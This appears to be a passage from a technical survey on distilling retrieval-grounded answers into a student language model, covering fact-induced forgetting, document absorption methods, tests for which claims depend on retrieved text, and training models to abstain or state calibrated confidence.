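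Kaplan and colleagues tested that prediction with invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact in both conditions, even with a million places. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 points with any number of coded ones. Running out of storage can't explain the difference, since both sets contained the same number of facts.

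With 10,000 facts, the loss was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two grades of partly scrambled names, and 10.3 for the full name-like strings. This order matched how closely the untrained model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities.

Their explanation treats the model's factual memory as a table of associations. Each subject has a vector k (its key) and each answer has a vector u. Training on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by approximately

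$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures the overlap between the two subjects. "Bergadena" overlaps with Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece too. A code has little overlap with Milan and barely moves it. By the same reasoning, learning the Kestrel-4's figure should disturb whatever the student knows about the Kestrel-3 more than what it knows about Milan.

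The experiment is strong evidence against a general habit of guessing as the cause of this forgetting. A narrower habit could still be the cause, because a model that had learned to guess only about code-like names would give the same result. The experiment also tested only facts the model had once known, so it doesn't show whether training makes a student invent figures for the Kestrel-5. The averaging argument still applies to that question.

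Researchers disagree about where in the network the damage happens. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of their stored information about the original people and had learned very little about the new ones. Attention, which lets a model draw on earlier words, remained stable throughout. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in a toy network without attention, so they attribute the damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store many of the associations. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that training only the feed-forward layers produced almost the same learning and forgetting as training the whole model.

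Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, did see attention change. They also used invented biographies, but first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on some of them to control which facts it knew. Fine-tuning on unknown facts made the model pay less attention to the person's name when it answered. Penalizing changes in the attention layers' output reduced factual errors, which suggests that attention is part of the cause. The errors spread mainly to questions worded like the training examples, even when the meaning differed, and were much rarer on questions with the same meaning in different words.

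Dang and colleagues also found that the mixture of facts matters more than the total number of new ones. Each person in the dataset had a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. When every training example for one of these attributes was new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute for people it had already learned about fell by more than half after only three training passes. Accuracy declined gradually at first if the mixture included some already learned examples of the same attribute, but without them even a small number of new examples reduced it severely.

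That may explain why some studies find harm only after the model has learned the new facts, and others find it sooner. Gekhman and Kaplan mostly mixed known and unknown facts, whereas Zucchet and colleagues trained their models only on facts about new people, and the models lost less knowledge when facts about some of the old people were added. A set of document-grounded answers about turbines could easily contain only new facts, because people tend to use retrieval for things a model doesn't know.

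### Methods that try to store documents

Methods designed for absorption give an idea of how much a model can store.

Padmanabhan and colleagues face a practical problem: they have documents but no questions about them. Their method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), makes each document supply its own targets. It picks sentences at random, and for each one the teacher reads everything before it while the student reads only the sentence itself. The student learns to match the teacher's prediction for every token of that sentence:

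$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} D_{KL}\big(P_T(s_i \mid s_1 \ldots s_{i-1})\,\|\,P_S(s_i)\big)$$

Here s_i is the i-th sentence, I is the set of chosen sentences, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's predictions. Both models start with the same weights, and training updates only the student's.

Suppose the turbine report gives the output as 41 megawatts and later includes the sentence "The Kestrel-4's 41 megawatts exceeded the forecast." The teacher has the earlier passage in its context, so it gives "41" a probability close to 1. The student has only "The Kestrel-4's" in its context, so the loss trains it to store the figure in its weights. This works like training on a document-grounded answer, except that the target is a sentence from the document and the student is trained to match the teacher's full probabilities.

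The test of DiSC used 5,000 synthetic news passages describing changes in the world and 500 multiple-choice questions. The table compares DiSC with ordinary training on the passages and with an older method in which the teacher reads a passage and writes continuations for the student to learn from. The older method is the closest of the three to imitating a teacher's answers. Every model made one pass over the data. For each method, the table uses the learning rate that gave the best score among those that lowered results on tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding by no more than about five points.

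| Model | Before training | Ordinary training on the passages | Teacher-written continuations | DiSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.4 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 | 36.3 | 32.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 37.4 |

Even with the best method, the models got more than half the questions wrong. The questions were multiple choice, which is easier than producing the answer unaided. But the wrong options included outdated facts that the models may have learned earlier, so a wrong choice doesn't prove that a model stored nothing. On a biomedical set, DiSC raised Llama's score from 79.3 to 81.7, but that set has only about 200 questions, so the gain is about five more correct answers.

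Imitation can store more of the content when each document is stored separately. In *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each document its own small set of add-on weights, trained to reproduce the answers the model gave with the document in view. On SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia passages, a 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 13.5% of the time with neither the add-on nor the document, 43.3% with the matching document's add-on and 78.2% with the document itself. The add-on closed a little under half the gap. For a half-billion-parameter model it closed more than three quarters, mainly because the smaller model was worse at using the document when it was in view.

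Those figures hold only if someone has already chosen the right add-on for each question. Zheng and colleagues also tested methods that write documents one after another into a single add-on. After the last document, these methods almost never produced an exact answer. The result shows that later documents can easily overwrite earlier ones, though shuffling all the documents together mostly avoids this.

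Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, too recent for the model to know about, and generated a set of questions and answers about five times as long as the articles. The teacher's prompt included the article and the answer. After on-policy self-distillation, the student scored 89% on a strict measure of accuracy without the articles. Having so many questions about a small collection is probably close to ideal for storing its content in the weights.

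*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) reports closed-book gains on science questions, from 45.2 to 75.5 for a 14-billion-parameter model. These scores are a less clear measure of stored facts, since answering science questions also takes skill.

### The reverse of target rewriting

*R1-Searcher++* comes closest to deliberately doing what target rewriting is meant to prevent. In that paper, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve questions with a search engine. They masked the search results from the loss.

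The developers then added a memorization step. Whenever the model solved a question by searching, they gave the documents it had found to a separate rewriting model, which used them to write a new solution without any searches. If the solution reached the correct answer, they added it to a second training set, where the student learned to produce it from the question alone, using the ordinary loss. For the Kestrel-4, this would replace "search for the trial output, read the report, answer 41" with reasoning in which the student recalls the figure. The developers limited the weight of this loss so that the student would not stop searching altogether.

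The step helped somewhat. The table shows results on two sets of questions that require several facts each, with and without it.

| Test | Answers judged correct, without memorization | With memorization | Searches per question, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 57.2% | 59.2% | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| MuSiQue | 29.4% | 32.8% | 2.09 | 2.06 |

Song and colleagues tested the trained model only with search available, so its closed-book recall can't be compared with DiSC's. The number of searches is at best indirect evidence of recall, and it hardly changed. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so a two-point difference there amounts to two or three questions. Both tests also use questions from outside the training sets, which may seldom have required the memorized facts. The experiment shows that developers can automate the conversion from searching to recalling, but it doesn't measure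 how many facts the student kept.

### Repetition, wording, loss and familiarity

Repetition seems to matter most. Zucchet and colleagues' small models, trained from scratch on the biographies, quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was, then stopped improving for a while. During this plateau, their loss equalled the best achievable from these frequencies alone, without information about any individual. This is the "average" student from the turbine example. The models began to link particular names to particular facts only after the plateau.

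The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. With more people, each one appears less often, so the model has fewer chances to learn which facts go with which name. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the rarer people took longer to learn. A pretrained student can already recall facts, so it should get past this stage sooner. Still, a fact that appears in hundreds of training answers is far more likely to be stored in its weights than one that appears once. Limited capacity is unlikely to prevent this memorization, since Kaplan and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model learned a million invented facts.

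Varied wording affects whether the student can use what it has stored. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish remembering the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from knowing the fact and being able to state it in other words. They tested their models on facts about people, using wordings that had not appeared with that person in training, and they consider varied text essential for this kind of knowledge. A student that saw one sentence about the Kestrel-4 might therefore complete that sentence correctly but fail on a differently worded question. If a hundred users ask about the same report in their own ways, the teacher's answers provide the variation without anyone planning it.

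Rewording alone does not reliably increase absorption. When Padmanabhan and colleagues had each model rephrase the news passages before training on them, scores rose by about two points for two models but fell by 6.5 and 3.2 points for the other two. But they were trying to match the text to each model's usual style, not to produce many versions of each fact.

The choice of loss also matters, and its effect depends on how sure the teacher is. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary text, and compared learning from the text alone with learning partly from a teacher's probabilities. Using the teacher's probabilities improved the student's reasoning but slowed its learning of facts. By that stage of training, the student already knew most of the facts the teacher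 was sure of, so the teacher gave the weakest guidance on the facts left to learn.

The size of the effect follows from the update rule in the turbine example. The push on a token is proportional to the gap between the teacher's probability q and the student's p, and ordinary text counts as q = 1. If the student doesn't know a fact, p is near zero, so an equal mixture of ordinary text and the teacher's probabilities gives about (1 + q)/2 of the push from ordinary text alone. If the teacher doesn't know the fact either, q is also near zero and the push is about half, which is what He and colleagues measured for the facts their teacher was least sure of.

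Their teacher had no documents, whereas a teacher that can see the trial report gives "41" a probability close to 1. Training on that probability pushes the student toward "41" almost as strongly as training on a saved answer. Switching from saved answers to the teacher's probabilities should therefore do little to keep the documents' facts out of the student, although nobody in these studies tested that directly.

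The student also learns less when the teacher is given less information. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell from 89% to 75% when the teacher had only the article, without the answer. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar drop when the teacher saw only the final answer to a problem instead of a full solution. On one task that required arithmetic in base 9, a teacher that saw only the final answer did not write its calculations in base 9, and the student hardly ever did either. A fact in a retrieved report is unlikely to be absorbed if it never affects what the teacher writes.

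What the student learns from a training pair depends on what it already knows. If it already knows the Kestrel-4's output, it mostly learns how to answer such questions, and it learns this quickly. If the figure is new, the student needs many more passes to store it, and those passes can damage its existing knowledge. Partly known facts fall in between. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, training on WeaklyKnown pairs for 50 passes lowered the test score from 39.2% to 35.4%, a much smaller loss than with Unknown pairs but a larger one than with MaybeKnown pairs.

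## How can one tell which answers depend on the retrieved text?

A developer who wants to rewrite document-grounded answers first has to decide which ones, because many contain facts the student already knows. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested whether models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could recall names from Wikipedia pages without seeing the page. The models recalled roughly half of them. With documents like these, rewriting every document-grounded answer could be a mistake about half the time, and each mistake would teach the student to search for, or decline to state, something it knows.

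Two tests help identify answers that depend on the retrieved text. A document comparison measures how much the text changed the teacher's answer, and a closed-book test checks whether the student can give the answer without that text.

### Comparing the teacher with and without the document

For a question q, a document d and an answer a, the comparison is

$$\Delta = \log p(a \mid q, d) - \log p(a \mid q)$$

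where both probabilities come from the teacher. The developer runs the teacher twice over the saved answer, once with the document in the prompt and once without, and records the probability of each token. If Δ is near zero, the teacher would have been about as likely to write the answer without the document.

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so Δ is a sum over tokens, and the developer can see which words contribute to it. Here are some invented numbers for the Kestrel-4, using natural logarithms.

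| Part of the answer | Probability with the report | Probability without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Kestrel-4 turbine reached | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 41 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 6.89 |
| megawatts | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| in trials. | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Whole answer | 0.41 | 0.00008 | 8.49 |

The figure accounts for about four fifths of the total. Most of the rest comes from phrasing that the teacher took from the report. In a long answer, twenty such phrases would add up to nearly 14 even if the answer contained no new facts, so the total is a poor guide to which answers depend on the retrieved text.

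Averaging has the opposite problem, since it can hide a large difference in a few tokens. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean difference per token to study how hidden solutions affect a teacher's scoring. In a hundred-token answer about the turbine, the figure 41 would add only 0.07 to that mean. It makes more sense to look for individual words or claims with a large difference.

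### What else changes the teacher's answer

Most of the raw difference between teacher and student can come from things other than the document's content. Hossain and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen3, which has a "thinking" mode for reasoning at length before answering. They turned this mode on in the teacher's prompt and off in the student's. They then added the other features of the teacher's prompt, along with thinking mode, to the student's prompt one at a time and measured how much of the gap between the two distributions each one produced.

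| Added to the prompt | Share of the gap, 1.7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| The template that turns on thinking mode | 55.0% |
| A block for the reference solution, with its instructions | 15.4% |
| The content of the reference solution | 29.6% |

At 4 billion parameters, the content's share fell to 17.3%. These shares depend on the order in which the three were added, although a second measure of the gap ranked them the same way. The shares are also for long mathematical attempts. For a token like "41", the content would presumably account for nearly all of the difference.

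Training results also indicate that extra text can change how a teacher writes even if it contains nothing about the question. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained three Qwen3 models with a thinking-mode teacher. The average score rose from 53.5 to 56.2 when the teacher had the solution, and to 55.4 when it didn't. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 28.5% to 55.8% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 45.0% when the teacher had the solution to the actual problem. In a separate experiment, physics examples significantly reduced accuracy on algebra questions.

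The developer can remove much of this by using the same weights, template and settings for both runs, so that only the document differs. That still leaves the effect of having any document at all. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, handle this with a placebo, a reference of similar length from another problem, and subtract its effect. If d′ is the placebo, the terms without a document cancel:

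$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = \log p(a \mid q, d) - \log p(a \mid q, d')$$

The placebo must be the same kind of text as the retrieved document, but it must not contain the answer. For the Kestrel-4, it could be a trial report on a pump. Suppose that with the pump report in context, the teacher gives the opening words a probability of 0.55 and "41" a probability of 0.002. The difference for the opening words then drops from 0.69 to 0.09, while the difference for "41" drops only from 6.89 to 6.19.

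### A rule or a fact

A large difference in content still doesn't mean the answer needs rewriting. The retrieved page might be a style guide that requires engineers to give outputs in megawatts and name the test site. It would change the teacher's answers a lot, but the student could learn to follow it from examples.

This distinction comes from *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which Koyluoglu cites. In that study, students absorbed a fixed system prompt with no loss of accuracy, but the training failed when the extra text was the answer to a single mathematics problem.

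Other groups have reported gains from hidden mathematics solutions, which seems to contradict this. But the student probably did not learn the solution's content if much of the gain remains when the solution is missing or belongs to another problem, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues and Ichihara and colleagues.

Some facts about a single question are also harmless, because the question contains them. Koyluoglu trained a small model to write advice for another model. In a shopping task, the advice included the colour and size to select, which the small model copied from the shopper's request without error. In a database task, the most useful advice named tables and columns that the small model couldn't see, and its advice produced only about a quarter of the improvement that the teacher's advice had.

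A developer could therefore check whether the same passage changes the answers to many questions in the same way. If it does, the passage probably contains a rule, and those targets can stay. If it changes only one answer, and nothing in the question implies the new content, the developer would next check whether the student knows that content.

### Asking the student without the document

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a closed-book test, called knowledge probing, that Meta used to prepare training data for its Llama 3 models. The developers took a passage from the pre-training data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. They sampled several answers from Llama 3, then had it judge each one for informativeness and for correctness against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to serve as the training target.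 The informativeness check excludes answers such as "I'm not sure", which are not correct but need no fixing.

Meta took its passages from text Llama 3 had trained on, so the model had at least had a chance to learn the facts, whereas a retrieved report may be newer than the student's training data. Llama 3 also performed every step of Meta's procedure, but here the teacher and student may be different models. The developer has to question the student itself, because what a large teacher knows is a poor guide to what a small student knows.

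The developer also needs a rule for scoring the answers. Brink and colleagues counted a name as known if any of three prompts produced it. That rule suited their purpose of collecting definitely unknown names, but it is too lenient for the turbine data. Suppose the student picks 38, 41, 44 or 47 megawatts with equal probability. It has a 94% chance of producing the correct answer, 41, at least once in ten attempts. If the developer requires at least seven correct answers out of ten, its chance of passing falls to about 0.4%.

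A stricter threshold also flags partly known facts, like those in Gekhman's middle classes, for rewriting. Varying the wording of the question helps catch facts the student has learned only as a fixed sentence.

The test works when the student's knowledge is outdated. If the student answers "41" every time but the latest report gives 44, its answers count as wrong, and the developer replaces the target.

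### The four cases

The two tests give four combinations of results. The table shows one claim for each, from an answer about turbines that a large teacher wrote for a small student.

| Claim | Did the document change the teacher's answer? | Does the student know it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Kestrel-4 reached 41 megawatts | Yes | No | Replace it with a search call, or with an abstention if the student will have no search tool |
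| The Kestrel-3 reached 38 megawatts | Yes | Yes | Keep it, unless the figure is likely to change |
| John Barber patented a gas turbine in 1791 | No | No | Replace it, and check that a search finds the fact before using a search call |
| A megawatt is a million watts | No | Yes | Keep it |

The developer decides whether to rewrite an answer mainly from the closed-book test. The document comparison helps the developer choose a replacement, because a large difference shows that the search system found a document containing the answer.

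The Kestrel-3 claim is the hard case because the teacher took the figure from the report, but the student may already know it from training on newer or different text. If so, keeping the claim adds no new fact to the weights and gives the student practice in stating what it knows. A rule based only on the document comparison would replace the claim anyway. This case is rarer when teacher and student share the same weights, because the teacher would then likely have stated any fact the student knows well, even without the report.

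Such claims shouldn't always be kept. If engineers retest the turbine every year, a search is better even for a figure the student knows today. If the fact is personal or dangerous, another training example could strengthen the student's memory of it. Rewriting the example would avoid that, but wouldn't remove what the student has already memorized.

The Barber claim is the opposite case, and the document comparison misses it. The teacher has memorized the patent date, so the report doesn't change the probability it assigns to that date. The student still has to produce a date it hasn't learned, which is the problem Schulman described with no documents involved. The claim also didn't come from a retrieved page, so the developer should check that it is true and run a new search before writing a search trajectory for it.

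### Splitting an answer into claims

Most answers mix several of these cases. Suppose the teacher writes, "The Kestrel-4 is a gas turbine. It reached 41 megawatts in trials, 3 more than the Kestrel-3." Discarding the whole answer would lose a statement the student could safely learn from. The developer can instead have a language model list the claims, turn each into a question, and run both tests on every one.

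If the student can identify the Kestrel-4 as a gas turbine but can't give its output, the new target could be "The Kestrel-4 is a gas turbine, but I don't know what output it reached in trials." The target must also omit the comparison with the Kestrel-3, even though it doesn't mention 41, because a student that can recall the figure 38 could add 3 to get 41.

Scoring each claim by itself catches some claims that depend on the report but would be missed if they were scored inside the full answer. Each token's probability depends on the words before it, so if the teacher mentions 41 megawatts twice, it can copy the second mention from the first. The report then makes almost no difference to the probability of the second mention.

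Lin and colleagues' retrieval-backed biographies contained about 34 claims each, so sampling ten closed-book answers per claim would require about 340 answers for a single biography. The developer can avoid some of this work by stopping once a claim can no longer reach the threshold. If the threshold is seven correct answers out of ten, for instance, the developer can stop after the fourth wrong answer.

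*Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that splits a response into factual statements, scores each one using altered versions of it, and softens the doubtful ones. It adds words such as "likely", or changes "in 1945" to "around 1945" and "exactly four" to "approximately four". This may be useful when correcting an answer for a reader, but a student trained on "approximately 41 megawatts" would still learn the figure.

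Probabilities may not be the best way to find every claim that needs attention. Maniparambil and colleagues gave a teacher the reference solution to a problem and examined how its probabilities shifted along a student's wrong attempt. The shifts were hardly any larger at the student's errors than elsewhere. Models with the same reference did better when they wrote out a list of errors instead. The strongest, GPT-5.2, quoted a passage within five sentences of a confirmed error in 57% to 67% of attempts, depending on the task. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reviewing its own work did so in 18% to 21%.

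Finding a mistake in a proof is harder than finding a figure copied from a report, so the result may not carry over directly. But it suggests checking the probabilities by having a strong model compare the answer with the document and quote the source of each claim.

### Detectors that read internal activations

Newer methods try to avoid some of this sampling by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Brink and colleagues built one to tell whether a model was answering from memory or from its prompt. If the model could produce a name in a closed-book test, they removed every mention of that name from the passage, so the model had to answer from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in the passage for the model to use.

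The best probes reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96, where macro-F1 averages performance over the two classes and 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the probes detected much more than differences in wording. The probes also transferred to two other question sets, with accuracies of 0.92 to 0.99.

The probe's training data lacks a case that matters for target rewriting. No example contained a name that the model both knew and could read in the passage, but teachers will often know an answer that is also in the passage. Somewhat reassuringly, the probe did work on another team's test, in which the passage contradicted what the model remembered. Even a perfect detector of this kind would only identify the source of the teacher's answer, so the developer would still have to find out what the student knows.

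*LUMOS* (2026) uses a probe for that second purpose. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and trains a classifier on the last-token activations to tell the two apart. The classifier's average score for correct answers to new questions serves as a measure of knowledge, regardless of what the model would have answered. But recognizing an answer is easier than producing one. The probe could give "41" a high score even if the student never produces it when asked, so closed-book sampling is closer to the task the student will face.

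### What each mistake costs

If the developer fails to flag a claim the student doesn't know, the student may memorize it after enough repetition, or learn to invent similar facts. If the developer rewrites a claim the student does know, the student learns to refuse or search when it doesn't need to.

Call the cost of a missed claim M and the cost of a false alarm F, and let k be the estimated chance that the student knows the claim. Keeping the claim has an expected cost of (1 − k)M, and rewriting it has an expected cost of kF. Rewriting is therefore the better choice when

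$$k < \frac{M}{M + F}$$

If a missed claim is three times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should rewrite any claim the student has less than a 75% chance of knowing. A false alarm is usually less bad when it leads to a search than when it leads to a refusal, because a needless search takes time and money but still gets the user an answer. If a missed claim is nine times as bad as a needless search, the threshold rises to 90%.

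No experiment has established general values for these quantities, and they vary between claims in the same document. M is very high for the name of the engineer injured in the Kestrel-4 trials, so a threshold close to 100% makes sense. The number of blades on the turbine is public and won't change, so the developer can accept a few misses.

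## What happens when the answer is replaced by "I don't know" or a stated confidence?

Students trained to say "I don't know" about facts they lack give far fewer wrong answers, but they also decline questions they could have answered. This tradeoff depends on which training answers the developer replaces with refusals and how the refusals are worded. The main experiments took their training answers from ordinary question sets, not from a teacher with retrieved documents, so we are only inferring that the results apply to document-grounded answers.

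### The first refusal targets

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once from memory. They labelled a question certain if the model's answer matched the reference, and uncertain otherwise. They then edited the targets to reflect these labels and fine-tuned the model on the whole set for one pass.

Zhang and colleagues' main version keeps the reference answer and adds a line about whether the model is sure, ending in "I am sure" or "I am unsure". For the Kestrel-4, the target would still include 41 megawatts, like the hedged answer described earlier. They preferred this version because replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty discards labels the model could learn from. A developer who wants to keep the documents' facts out of the weights, however, needs to replace the answer.

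The table shows how the replacement version performed with a 13-billion-parameter model on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. The figures in the last two columns come from multiplying the published accuracy and answer rates.

| Test questions | Training | Share answered | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics seen in training | Reference answers | 100% | 66.5% | 33.5% |
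| Topics seen in training | Refusals for uncertain questions | 44.0% | 38.3% | 5.7% |
| New topics | Reference answers | 100% | 41.8% | 58.2% |
| New topics | Refusals for uncertain questions | 30.2% | 23.0% | 7.2% |

Refusal clearly carried over to new topics, where wrong answers fell from 58.2% to 7.2%. Correct answers fell by more than two fifths on both familiar and new topics, but this overstates how many the student withheld, because ordinary fine-tuning had also improved the model's accuracy. Compared with the model before any fine-tuning, which got 41.5% right on familiar topics and 34.5% on new ones, the refusing student lost few correct answers on familiar topics and about a third on new ones.

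Zhang and colleagues also asked about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of an invented animal called the Leogoteo. The 13-billion-parameter model trained to refuse declined 99.9% of these questions, compared with 2.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. These questions are similar to asking about the Kestrel-5. However, a student that refuses nearly everything would also pass this test. The 7-billion-parameter version declined about 90% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, even in subjects it had trained on.

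The wording of their refusals is also a problem, because the sixteen phrases they used include not only "I'm not sure" but also "It is not known" and "There is no scientific evidence". Asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, the model replied that it is not known, when the reference answer was Miami. If a student answers that nobody knows the Kestrel-4's output, it makes a new unsupported claim. The refusal should be only about the student's own knowledge, as "I don't know" is.

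### Why refusals have to match the student's gaps

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why a few thousand refusals can affect questions that are not in the training set. A model facing a strange question tends to repeat whatever it learned to say on strange questions. When it has no useful associations for a group of training questions, it can still lower its loss by making one "blind guess" for all of them:

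$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where s_i is the target for question i. This is the "average" student from the turbine example, with the average taken only over questions the student finds unfamiliar. If the targets for those questions are all figures, the blind guess is a figure. If they are all "I don't know", so is the guess.

Llama 2 7B was trained on trivia questions with three different sets of targets. When every target was the reference answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", it refused more often as questions became less familiar. The third set had the same number of "I don't know" targets, but assigned to questions at random, and the model then refused at about the same rate however familiar the question was.

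Arbitrarily adding refusals to the rewritten targets won't teach a student to recognize gaps in its knowledge, which is another reason to base the refusals on the student's own closed-book answers.

### Stated confidence as a target

Depending on the threshold, a refusal target treats a student that is right nine times in ten either like one that is always right or like one that is never right. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) tried finer-grained targets in *Alignment for Honesty*. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and used the share of correct answers as the model's confidence. If nine were correct, the target became "I'm about 90% confident to answer the question correctly", followed by the answer. If none was correct, the target was an apology for being unable to answer.

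They compared this with plain refusals and with a version that kept all ten samples as separate training examples, replacing only the wrong ones with refusals. The first two columns below come from trivia questions, and the third comes from questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model couldn't have known.

| Method | Declined, of questions it could not answer | Declined, of questions it used to get right | Declined, of questions about new papers |
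|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt permitting refusal, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Plain refusals | 47.7% | 9.9% | 34.2% |
| Refusals, with confidence as a number on other answers | 61.1% | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Refusals, with confidence in words on other answers | 58.9% | 10.7% | 79.9% |
| All ten samples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 86.2% |

The plain and confidence versions used the same rule to decide which questions got refusals. Adding a confidence statement to the other answers raised refusals about the new papers from 34.2% to 87.3%, perhaps because it trained the model to estimate how reliable its answers were. The ten-sample version had the highest refusal rate on trivia, but on another question set it refused 24.4% of the questions the original model answered correctly.

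To check whether such statements can be trusted, a developer measures calibration: of the answers given with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a student gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 right, then gives 40 at 50% and gets 20 right. The first group is off by 20 points and the second by none, so the error is 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.12.

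A student can have a low calibration error and still know little. If it guesses among four equally likely figures for every turbine and always says it is 25% confident, its error is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured whether correct answers had higher stated confidence than wrong ones.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Someone still has to decide how sure is sure enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and scoring accordingly: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the student has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

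$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when q is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (2 in the paper's text, but 3 by its formula). If the student is 60% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If it is 90% sure, its expected score is +0.6, so it should answer. This penalty matches the earlier case in which a missed claim was three times as bad as a false alarm, which also gave a threshold of 75%.

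Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the same rule with t = 0. The student that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 from guessing and 0 from saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way. A developer who rewrites thousands of targets and then tunes the student for benchmark scores could easily undo the effect of the rewriting.

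### Rewarding abstention

Kalai and colleagues proposed their rule for tests, but it can also serve as a training reward. Reinforcement learning rewards the student for its own answers, so nobody has to write refusals in advance. Kang and colleagues had already tried this, with +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Their model guessed at unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but declined them when abstaining scored 0. By the formula above, if abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile only above 60% confidence.

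*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. The paper compares this with other training methods, including a version of R-Tuning that assigned a refusal to a question only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. The table gives closed-book averages over four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B.

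| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Rewards for right or wrong only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

R-Tuning and the three-way reward produced nearly the same number of abstentions, but the model trained with the three-way reward answered 11 percentage points more questions correctly. It was also much better at choosing which questions to decline. With Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning produced slightly fewer wrong answers than the three-way reward (11.3% against 12.9%), but only about half as many correct ones.

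Tests with retrieved passages also supported their choice of 0 for abstaining. Changing it to −0.5 raised wrong answers from 19.4% to 26.9%, while +0.5 lowered them to 15.8% but raised abstentions from 24.0% to 33.7%. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, similarly found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely lowering accuracy, particularly in larger models.

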